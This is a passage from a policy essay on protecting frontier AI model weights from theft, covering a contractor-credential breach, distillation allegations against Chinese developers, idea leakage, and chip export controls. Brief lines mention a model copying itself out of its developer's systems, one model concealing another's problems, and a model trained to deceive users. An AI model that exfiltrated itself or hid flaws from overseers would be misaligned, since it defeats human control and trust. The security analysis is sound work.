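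The April incident was the most serious for a restricted model. The group met in a private Discord channel and collected information about unreleased AI models. It got in with the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that did evaluations for Anthropic, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The group told Bloomberg it gained access on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model (Tech Brew, 2026). Bloomberg published the story two weeks later, after seeing screenshots and a live demonstration. A person familiar with the matter said the group had used the model regularly, though not for hacking.

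According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access went beyond the contractor's systems or affected its own. If that is right, the group could send requests to Mythos Preview but never held a copy, so Anthropic could cut off its access, which no developer can do to a thief who has the weights. Better protection for the weights might not have prevented this breach, because the group used a login meant to give access to the model's answers. The case is still relevant to weight theft, because it suggests that Anthropic hadn't controlled its contractors' access well, and a state could recruit a contractor as easily as a hobbyist group could.

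Weight security also has to stop a model from copying itself out of the developer's systems.

The December report that placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below SL3 also described their systems as highly vulnerable to state hackers, including Chinese ones, according to EconoTimes. If so, the companies' security is weakest against the attackers with the most uses for an unreleased model.

A few days earlier, Anthropic had announced that it was postponing the first stage of training for its next frontier model from November to January, partly to improve the security of its weights. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay wasn't a response to an incident. The company also set up tightly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security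 issues in its internal systems. According to Mathur, Amodei thinks other companies would find a similar number. Anthropic's total is weak evidence of how well protected the weights are now, because it doesn't separate trivial flaws from ones that could have led to a theft.

Outsiders can't easily check these claims. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic is the only source for the original and new training dates, and decides for itself when its security is good enough. But the delay also appeared in Anthropic's share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so even this critic believes there was some delay.

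### Protecting internal models first

*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes "differential security". A developer would protect its riskiest internal models more strongly than its public ones, starting with any that add to the risk posed by its best public model. Those first models would need protection broadly equal to SL4 or higher.

To find those models, the developer would first make a full inventory, including small variants that only a few researchers use. An automated process would then decide which need thorough testing, based on what each model can do, which internal systems it can reach, how it differs from the model it came from, and what would happen if someone stole or hijacked it. The developer could use AI for some of this, though the essay warns that one model might conceal problems with another.

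OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already requires extra safeguards during development for any model that has reached, or is likely to reach, its "Critical" level of dangerous ability, even if the company never releases it. But a variant that nobody tests can't trigger the rule, and the rule doesn't cover a model that is more dangerous than the public version but still below Critical.

Much of the futility argument doesn't apply to the proposal, because a developer would spend the most on securing models that have no free substitute. The developer could also test stricter security on a small scale before extending it to the whole company.

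Much of the burden of tighter security would fall on researchers. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage argues that a company that sharply tightens security on its own will slow its research and products. Restricting access to the weights makes it harder for some employees to contribute, and dividing up information means that fewer people see each part of the work. He adds that a hacked company may suffer no consequences if the public never finds out, so there is little commercial pressure to accept these drawbacks. Joint research into better security tools could reduce them.

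The burden would vary with the type of model. A developer could keep a version trained on dangerous biology in an isolated room, because only a few specialists need it. It couldn't isolate a model that writes most of the company's code, although a rival would probably want that model most. Most employees could still use the coding model through an interface that returns only answers, but those who train models or study their internal workings need closer access and would lose the most time. *Closing the AI Security Gap* therefore recommends that companies ask staff how stricter rules would affect their work, and offer security teams help such as counselling and flexible working arrangements.

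### Do current duties cover internal models?

Existing rules cover some internal models, but none clearly requires stronger protection for them. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice promise to secure models during development as well as after release, so their duty can cover much of r. The AI Act itself is mainly about models on the market, so it is less certain to apply to a variant that never goes on sale. California's law explicitly covers unreleased weights, but it only requires developers to describe their own security measures and follow them.

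The Code's exemption also fits some internal models badly because it compares capabilities. A model that researchers have trained to deceive its users could fall outside the duty because a downloadable model is more capable. The comparison also does not measure how much harm an attacker could do by hijacking a model that can reach the company's training systems.

The US executive order of June 2026 asks developers to let the government examine certain models up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them, according to R&D World. A company could use a model internally for months before that review. The Frontier Act, a bill introduced in July, would let the government suspend a model's development as well as its deployment, but only if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

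In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law that would require companies to assess security risks before they train a frontier model or use one internally. Mathur reports that regulators could also block training or internal use if they found the risk unacceptable. Such a law might force a developer with poor security to fix it before there were any weights to steal.

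## Can rivals catch up without stealing weights?

A developer that has fallen behind can catch up in at least four ways without stealing weights. It can do its own research, learn from published papers and models, train on a stronger model's answers, or obtain a competitor's unpublished ideas. If any of these works as well as stealing weights, a rule requiring developers to secure their weights does little to slow a rival developer.

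| Route | What it gives the follower | What it leaves out | Does weight security affect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent research | New methods | What competitors know and keep secret | No |
| Published papers and open models | Methods to copy, and models to build on | Closed developers' secret methods and best models | No |
| Distillation | Examples of a stronger model's answers | The weights, and any skill the follower didn't ask about | Hardly, because the answers are for sale |
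| Leaked research ideas | Methods that can improve every later model | A finished model, and the hardware to train one | Partly, because weights can reveal some methods |

### Research and imitation

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can compensate for the shortfall. Several Chinese companies are in roughly this position. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

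Scarce computing power gives these companies a reason to look for efficient methods, and DeepSeek has found some. But testing a new method also takes computing power, and AI companies spend most of theirs on experiments. Modern language models, the laws that predict how they improve with size, and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google. Epoch therefore doubts that the smaller companies can out-invent the larger ones.

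Copying is faster than inventing, partly because a follower already knows it can be done. A small academic team came close to matching AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months, although only its broad design was public at the time. The team's program scored 80.3% on one measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. After OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, several competitors had their own within months, and Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic needed only about two weeks.

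Even a follower that understands a new method at once must still train a model with it. That might take three months, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime. Leaders also read followers' papers, so published research doesn't favour followers as much as it might seem to.

Developers can also train new models on the output of open ones. The American company Thinking Machines trained its Inkling model partly on data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. It could do so legally, whereas the terms for GPT and Claude prohibit using their output this way.

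### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, to produce similar answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

A language model gives every possible next word a probability. In the original distillation technique, from 2015, the student model learned to match all the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gave one word 60% and another 30%, the student learned both numbers. A customer of a closed model sees only the word the model chose. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that the original technique is therefore impossible through a paid interface.

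Developers of closed models also tend to hide the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the Allen Institute for AI, argues that answers are hard to learn from without this reasoning, so distillers look for ways to extract it (*How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*). He thinks distillation helps most early in post-training, when about a million good examples can show a model how to approach a new kind of task.

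After that, the student model needs reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and learns from which attempts succeed. Because the attempts have to be its own, a teacher's answers can't replace this stage, which now contributes more of a model's final ability than it used to. Lambert concludes that distillation is becoming less important.

A student model can also seem closer to its teacher in ability than it is. DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into several smaller ones using about 800,000 examples. The student with 7 billion parameters scored 92.8% on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, close to R1's 97.3%. But on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 49.1%, compared with R1's 71.5%.

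Chinese companies often use distillation to put selected skills into small models that are cheap to run, rather than to make a complete copy of a larger one. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into industry.

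None of this requires access to the weights, so a developer could protect them to SL5 and still sell a million answers to a competitor that uses a false name.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude by generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

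Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers allegedly went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place. The company also says that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

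Anthropic based these attributions on internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies. Some of the details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders have to trust Anthropic's account of its own records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused.

The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the developers gained. Lambert estimated in his newsletter, Interconnects, that Moonshot and MiniMax could have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. The comparable training set for Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, had 20 billion. He thought the data Moonshot and MiniMax collected could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but that DeepSeek's share was too small to matter.

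Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million suspect exchanges by September and linked them to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

The US government made a more specific accusation on 22 July, when Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said it had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* quotes his claim that Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between ways of accessing American models to avoid detection.

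Moonshot denied the accusation and told a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. China's Commerce Ministry also rejected the accusation and argued that distillation was common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). Elon Musk's testimony that his company distilled OpenAI's models to develop Grok supports the ministry's claim that the practice is common.

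Several researchers doubted the timing. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a Moonshot employee who joked that the company must have trained a new frontier model in just 15 days, since Fable became public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July. Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute also thought two weeks was too short to collect the data, train the model and release it, according to Punto Informatico's *Kimi K3 ha distillato Claude Fable?*. Lambert thought Fable probably had no effect on K3.

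The 15-day argument is strong, but it doesn't cover the short time in June when Fable 5 was also available, before Anthropic switched it off in response to the Commerce Department's letter. Moonshot could have used some of its answers from that period late in K3's post-training, but could hardly have used them in the model's long first training run.

There is better evidence that Moonshot used Claude in some form. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. This suggests that the training data contained Claude's answers, but those answers could have come from the older Claude models that Anthropic said Moonshot had targeted before February.

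In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi disagrees with Lambert and says Fable was probably the main source of K3's distilled data. But he calls distillation nothing close to the whole story, and notes that K3's provisional score on Epoch's index was exactly on the trend for Chinese models. A large, sudden benefit from Fable should have put K3 above that trend. A steady benefit from distillation could still fit the trend, though, because earlier Chinese models may have had the same help.

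### How much of the gap does distillation explain?

Nobody appears to have published an independent measurement of how many months distillation saves. In September, the National Security Agency and other US agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies of distilling American models. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures quantify distillation's role in China's AI industry.

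Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the computing power needed for broadly similar abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. This is the nearest thing to an estimate, and Epoch calls its evidence patchy. One example is Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as much text. Distillation was only part of the method, so it can't account for the whole reduction in training text.

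A rough calculation turns such a saving into months. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the growth in computing power used to train leading models at about fivefold a year, and the gain from better algorithms at about threefold. Together, these make the leaders' effective computing power grow about 15-fold a year. If distillation cuts the computing power a follower needs by a factor of k, it is worth

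months saved = 12 × ln(k) / ln(15)

A twofold saving equals about three months of the leaders' growth, a threefold saving about five months, and a fivefold saving about seven. If that growth slows, the same saving equals more months.

These results can be checked against the 80,000 Hours figures, which put Chinese developers about six and a half months closer to the leaders than their computing power alone would suggest. A fivefold saving from distillation would explain that entire difference, which would mean that their own research and published work contributed nothing. If both sets of figures are about right, the true saving is probably smaller.

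Recent attempts to stop distillation provide a more direct test. In November 2026 Z.ai missed the planned release date of GLM-5.5. An unnamed person cited in a Reuters report, carried by The Business Times, blamed this partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Safeguards had also slowed Moonshot. But new American limits on renting chips took effect in November too, so the two causes are hard to separate. Z.ai also released another model, GLM-5.4, that month.

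In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said he expects that blocking distillation would soon hurt post-training and so delay updates to existing models, while computing limits would hurt the first training runs of the next ones.

Most of the specialists who have commented expect Chinese developers to keep advancing without distilling American models. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, finds distillation useful for giving a model its first reasoning skills, but doesn't think losing it would massively hamper Chinese developers. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback, worst for independent companies such as Moonshot that lack the data a large technology group has. Hancock expects progress to slow but continue. These are informed opinions,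 and none includes a numerical estimate of the delay.

### Why ideas are harder to guard than a file

A leaked research idea can improve every model a rival trains afterwards, although it doesn't give the rival a model to run immediately, as stolen weights would. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival who had learned of it before publication could have made each of its later models more useful, but would still have needed the chips, data and engineers to train them.

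Unlike a huge weight file, a valuable idea may fit into a few sentences. Experts at one workshop said that even the attention mechanism used in modern language models could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Selling a product also reveals some of the ideas behind it. For example, anyone who tries a reasoning model can see that it reasons before answering, even if they can't see how its developer trained it to.

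The paper lists 44 ways to obtain ideas. Six are additions to those in RAND's earlier work on weights, and they include drawing researchers into conversation, exploiting former employees' knowledge and reading screens over people's shoulders. The experts worried most about people, including employees who reveal something by accident.

The main defence is to divide up knowledge so that few people have all of it. The report sets out five levels of protection against the same attackers as RAND's levels for weights. At level 2, a developer shares sensitive research only with the teams that need it. At level 3, it creates formal compartments, labels documents by sensitivity, bans personal devices from AI research and monitors staff for unusual behaviour. At level 4, it also encrypts each compartment separately, restricts foreign travel and plants false information to trace leaks. At level 5, staff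 work on the most sensitive ideas only at approved secure sites, and perhaps live there, and nobody may belong to more than one of the top compartments.

Such rules interfere with research more than weight security does, because researchers make progress by combining ideas from different areas. The experts mostly agreed that the highest levels of security would be costly, but they disagreed about whether the extra protection was worth it.

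Stolen weights can reveal some of a developer's ideas, so protecting the ideas also requires protecting the weights. But protecting the weights doesn't require protecting the ideas. A developer could reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and only level 2 for its ideas, and a weight-security mandate would allow that.

### Does a side route make the mandate pointless?

Another way to catch up defeats a rule requiring developers to secure their weights only if it gives a rival nearly everything that theft would. As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer is ten months behind the leader. Stealing the leader's weights would give it an equally good model at once, while distillation, which means training its own model on the leader's outputs, would save it four months.

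| Is distillation possible? | Months gained without theft | Months gained with theft | Added by the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| No | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Even with distillation available, theft saves this developer another six months. If distillation saved nine of the ten months, theft would save only one more, and securing the weights would do little to hold the developer back. The evidence doesn't support a figure that high. Epoch doubts that distillation can make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power, and a follower can't distil a model that its developer hasn't released.

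Stealing the weights also makes distillation more effective. Someone with the weights can read the model's hidden reasoning and record the probability it assigns to each possible next word, as in the original distillation technique. So even for a developer that only wants training data, buying a model's answers is an incomplete substitute for having its weights.

Few criminal gangs can train a competitive model, so distillation gives them hardly any substitute for stealing weights. They benefit only when a developer distils a closed model and publishes the result. Publication then weakens the case for a mandate by narrowing the capability gap between open and closed models.

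A state that wants to sabotage a model needs access to the original, and one looking for the model's weaknesses would learn far more from a copy of it than from another model trained on its answers. But a state that wants to build its own models for years might prefer a good research idea to any single set of weights, and weight security alone protects such ideas poorly.

### What happens when one route closes

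Distillation and theft are both ways to get a model's abilities, so blocking one makes the other more valuable. In the example, a rival gains six months by stealing the weights if it can also distill the model, and ten months if it can't. A developer that hides its model's reasoning and bans suspicious accounts therefore gives rivals more reason to steal the weights. Keeping its best model off the market has a stronger effect, because theft may then be the only way to get that model's abilities.

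Blocking distillation can also widen the gap between open and closed models. If better safeguards slowed open developers by two months, the gap would grow from four months to six, and the mandate in the earlier cost example would go from breaking even to clearly worthwhile.

Better weight security also makes fake accounts and recruited employees more attractive to a rival that might otherwise steal the weights. A state agency that can't reach the weights can still offer a researcher money to explain how the model works. A mandate that ignores research ideas could push some spies towards them, although these methods are cheap enough that a capable agency is probably using them already.

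But some routes work better together, so closing one makes the others less useful. Lambert describes distilled answers as the start of a long process of filtering, practice and adjustment. A leaked recipe for that process would make the same answers more useful, so a developer that protected its recipe would also reduce what a rival could gain from answers collected through fake accounts.

Distillation can also partly replace chips, because the teacher model's developer supplies the computing power that produces the answers. Interconnects argues that getting into a forbidden account is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of processors and setting them up. A Chinese developer that can't get enough chips therefore has a stronger reason to distil American models.

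## Do chip export controls make weight security more valuable?

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, partly to slow Chinese developers. Developers use these chips to train a model once, over months, and then to run many copies of it that answer questions and do work. Someone who steals the finished weights skips the training but still needs chips to run the model.

### What it takes to run a stolen model

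To run a model, a group of linked chips must hold all its weights in memory:

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte each, a common way to save space, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so ten of them could just hold the weights. But the model also needs memory for the conversations it is handling, and H200s usually come in servers of eight, so a realistic minimum for running it is two servers, or 16 chips.

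One copy can handle many requests at once, so 16 chips might be enough for a small team of hackers. A state that wanted to use the model throughout its economy would need far more. For comparison, an American rule from November 2026 lets foreign data centres give a Chinese company the use of up to about 750 H100 or H200 chips without a licence, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and that about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China.

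| Fleet | H200 chips | Copies of a model the size of Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest practical set-up | 16 | 1 |
| Most a Chinese company can rent before the licence rule applies | About 750 | About 46 |
| One large Chinese company's recent purchases | About 10,000 | About 625 |
| Chips waiting in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | About 37,500 |

Training a model takes many more chips than running a copy of it. Suppose a closed model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and an H200 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Training would take 8.7 million chip-days, or three months on about 96,000 chips. A company with 10,000 H200s would need almost two and a half years. If it stole the weights, it could run hundreds of copies as soon as it had set them up.

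The thief would still need chips to improve the model. In an essay for ChinaTalk, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of how OpenAI and Anthropic divide their computing power. The share they spend on the first long training run fell from 67% in early 2024 to a projected 7% in late 2026, while post-training's share rose from about 5% to 55%. In post-training a model makes huge numbers of attempts at tasks, so it also requires running many copies. A thief gets the results of all the post-training done so far, but without enough chips it would have to steal the next model too in order to keep up with the original developer.

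### Why the two policies seem to belong together

The usual argument is that chip controls and weight security each make the other more useful. If the controls slow Chinese developers, American models gain a larger lead and become more worth stealing. A theft would then undo much of what the controls achieved, because the thief would get a model it didn't have the chips to train.

Weights are also much easier to smuggle than chips. According to 80,000 Hours, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases of hard drives full of training data. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers there and fly home with it. That model was their own, but a stolen one would be just as portable, since a single portable drive can hold 1.4 terabytes.

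The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 covered chips, rented computing power and model weights together. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) explains that BIS saw a greater risk of evasion with weights than with chips, because a copy of the weights can be sent anywhere in the world instantly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on catastrophic risks from AI, supported the rule. Its *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) said that export policy should take into account the increasing importance of weight security.

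The November 2026 US rule tightened the controls on chips but formally removed the unenforced control on weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes. The old control wouldn't have stopped a thief, so its removal matters less for theft than it might seem. But the United States now puts a good deal of effort into keeping chips from Chinese developers while setting no general standard for protecting the weights trained on those chips.

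Amodei gives another reason to combine the policies. He argues that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as they lead China, so they should keep the lead as large as possible. If the United States used its lead to slow down, a theft of model weights could erase that lead after American developers had agreed to wait. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Without a target, supporters of stricter controls can always ask for a larger lead before they accept a slowdown.

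### Controls can also weaken the motive to steal

A state with fewer chips can run fewer copies of a stolen model, which makes the theft less useful to it. A simple formula includes both effects:

gain from theft = chips × (value per chip with the stolen model − value per chip with its own model)

In this example with invented figures, the state has 100 chips before the controls. Each chip produces work worth 60 with the state's own model and would produce work worth 100 with the stolen one. The controls then halve the number of chips and make the state's own model worse.

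| Situation | Chips | Value per chip, own model | Value per chip, stolen model | Gain from theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 100 | 60 | 100 | 4,000 |
| Controls weaken its model moderately | 50 | 40 | 100 | 3,000 |
| Controls weaken its model badly | 50 | 10 | 100 | 4,500 |

If the value of the state's own model falls but stays above 20, the state has less reason to steal than before. At 20 its incentive is unchanged, and below 20 it has more reason to steal.

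Leaky controls are more likely to strengthen the motive to steal weights. If the state kept 80 chips and its own model still fell to 40, the gain from theft would be 80 × 60 = 4,800. A state might be in this position if it could still buy chips good enough to run models but poorly suited to training them. Chinese firms bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards for AI work in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours. These cards are normally used for gaming and design, and fall just below the export limits.

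Even where the controls weaken the motive for theft, a theft could undo most of their effect. In the moderate case, the controls cut the state's total output from 100 × 60 = 6,000 to 50 × 40 = 2,000. The stolen model raises it to 50 × 100 = 5,000, which recovers three-quarters of the loss. So a government that relies on chip controls still has good reason to care about weight security.

The formula assumes that every chip is equally useful, which is reasonable for a model that does office work for millions of people but fits spying and sabotage poorly. An intelligence agency might need only a few dozen copies to search important software for flaws, and no export rule is likely to keep a few hundred chips from a major state. The controls hardly reduce the number of copies here, so their main effect is to give the stolen model an advantage over the alternatives.

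Criminals are in a similar position. A gang outside China needs few chips and can rent them. But the controls may slow the Chinese developers who publish the best open models, which would leave criminals with a worse free model to fall back on. In the earlier cost example, widening the gap from six months to nine would raise the yearly benefit of a security mandate from $1.5 billion to $2.4 billion.

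### How many chips does China have?

80,000 Hours says that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, but other estimates suggest a smaller lead. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and rented foreign capacity, and estimated that China had the equivalent of about 2.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, out of a world total of 20 million. Even if the United States had owned all the rest, its lead would have been only about sixfold. The estimates may differ partly because ChinaTalk counts the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and they may also refer to different dates.

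A second ChinaTalk analyst estimated how much computing China's AI industry needs and got 2.8 million. The two analysts didn't share their numbers until they had finished. But the second analyst called the method less precise and said both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

By either count, China has enough chips to run a stolen model at scale. If all 2.7 million had as much memory as an H200, they could run more than 160,000 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3. Most of the chips are presumably already in use, so running a stolen model would displace other work.

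China makes few advanced chips. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank cited by David Feith in a piece for the Hudson Institute, expects the United States to produce the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, and Huawei, China's leading chip designer, to produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000. That makes American output 43 to 111 times as large as Huawei's. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's 2026 output at under 4% of Nvidia's alone, falling to perhaps 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. Memory is a serious bottleneck. According to 80,000 Hours, only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips in 2026 used Chinese-made memory, and the rest relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes.

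China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which helps it run less efficient chips. Qian argues that the extra electricity can't make up for the shortage of advanced chips and memory. 80,000 Hours expects about two-thirds of China's AI computing power to come from American chips by the end of 2027, so American policy can still affect how much computing power China has.

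### The controls in December 2026

The United States first imposed broad limits on advanced chip sales to China in October 2022 and has tightened and loosened them several times since. Chinese developers now get American chips by buying them legally, smuggling them or renting them abroad.

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers its H200, a chip two generations behind its best. BIS changed its rules in January to consider applications case by case. Shipments to China couldn't exceed half the quantity sold to American customers, and chips that passed through the United States on the way faced a 25% tariff. The government approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies from December 2025 to May 2026, according to congressional committee figures described in Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*.

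Although the US had approved H200 sales to China, Beijing limited imports to encourage companies to use Chinese chips, which is why so many H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. China's shortage is therefore partly its own government's choice. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November it announced that it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

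Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, or about 3% of the world's AI computing power. At the top of Epoch's range, smuggled chips would have made up most of China's total. Trade records give some support for large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

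Recent prosecutions also involve large numbers of chips. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager, over the alleged illegal sale of 130 B300 servers to Chinese customers, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). Each server has eight chips, enough to run a copy of Kimi K3. American prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations under the Trump administration, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. They are also investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that Washington put on a trade blacklist in November. Business Today reports no charges against it.

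Enforcement can reduce smuggling. After the US government threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring export permits. Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours.

American law long allowed Chinese companies to rent chips abroad that they couldn't buy. The Institute for Progress estimated in October that rented foreign capacity would make up about 24% of China's computing power by the end of 2026 and 31% by the end of 2027, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. About three-quarters of the rented capacity was in Southeast Asia.

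The November rule, which took effect on the 19th, targets these rentals. A company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows the data centre will give a Chinese company more than about 750 H200s' worth of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also cover chips already installed, if the data centre starts using them that way. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule also applies when someone else uses the chips to train a model for a Chinese company. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions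 on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

If the rule ended all rentals, China would lose about a quarter of its computing power. In the invented example, the state would have 76 chips instead of 100, and it would have a stronger motive to steal if the value of its own model fell from 60 to below about 47. When the controls halved its chips, the value had to fall much further to strengthen that motive.

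The rule would do little to stop an intelligence agency from running a stolen model. The agency could use chips inside China or rent fewer than 750 chips through a front company. It might avoid foreign data centres anyway, because a stolen model is easier to discover on someone else's machines.

Chip policy can also change faster than a developer can improve its security. Within a year, the government began approving H200 sales and Nvidia stopped shipping the chips, while reaching SL3 alone can take up to twelve months. A security standard tied to the export rules would usually be out of date.

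### Do shortages make Chinese developers more efficient?

Chinese developers have said they are short of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that serving customers used up most of his team's computing resources, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research. Companies that want customers have little reason to advertise a shortage, so these statements are fairly good evidence that it is real.

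Critics of the controls argue that the chip shortage has pushed Chinese developers towards efficient methods and open release. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, says export restrictions forced Chinese developers to focus on different aspects of AI and that they responded with their own innovations. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a congressional committee that limited computing power and capital had helped turn China's AI industry towards efficient models and wide adoption. He also credited Beijing's own priorities, so the controls aren't the only cause.

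The controls backfire on training only if they prompt efficiency gains that more than make up for the lost chips. If they halve the number of chips a developer has, its methods must become more than twice as efficient as they would have been without the controls. Nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have invented with more chips, but they would still have had reasons to use them efficiently, as American companies do. Amazon, for example, says it won't have enough computing power to meet customer demand in 2026 or 2027.

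The best evidence for the objection is that China's models trail by only about half the 13 months that their computing power alone suggests. But the Institute for Progress estimates that distillation closes about half the gap and has the same effect as having four times as many chips. At the rate of growth used earlier for leading developers, a fourfold difference equals about six months. If that estimate is right, copying American models explains nearly all of China's better-than-expected performance, though home-grown efficiency explains more if the estimate is too high. Qian points out that a shortage of chips also holds research back, because researchers need them to try new ideas.

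Export controls plausibly encourage open release, but this is harder to test. A developer with too few chips to serve many customers can publish its weights and let others run the model on their own chips. But Meta published model weights when it had plenty of chips, so a shortage isn't the only reason to do so. To the extent that the controls encourage publication, they make weight security less valuable by giving would-be thieves a better free model.

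Efficient methods could also let a state run a stolen model on fewer chips. Suppose that in the moderate case, where the state has 50 chips, engineers doubled the work each chip could do. The state could then do as much as it once did with 100 chips, and its gain from theft would rise from 3,000 to 6,000, which is more than it was before the controls.

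## Will rivals keep publishing their best models?

The argument that securing weights is futile holds only while developers keep publishing models nearly as good as the best closed ones. They were still doing so in December 2026. But Alibaba, one of the most successful Chinese publishers of open models, had just kept its new flagship closed, and the Chinese government had proposed export rules that would give officials more control over major releases.

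### Why Chinese developers publish

An open release can make a little-known company famous. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that the attention DeepSeek received in January 2025 showed other Chinese start-ups how to attract investors and staff. Open release can also help a company short of chips, because users can run the model on their own hardware. Alibaba has another motive, because people who build on its Qwen models may later buy its cloud services.

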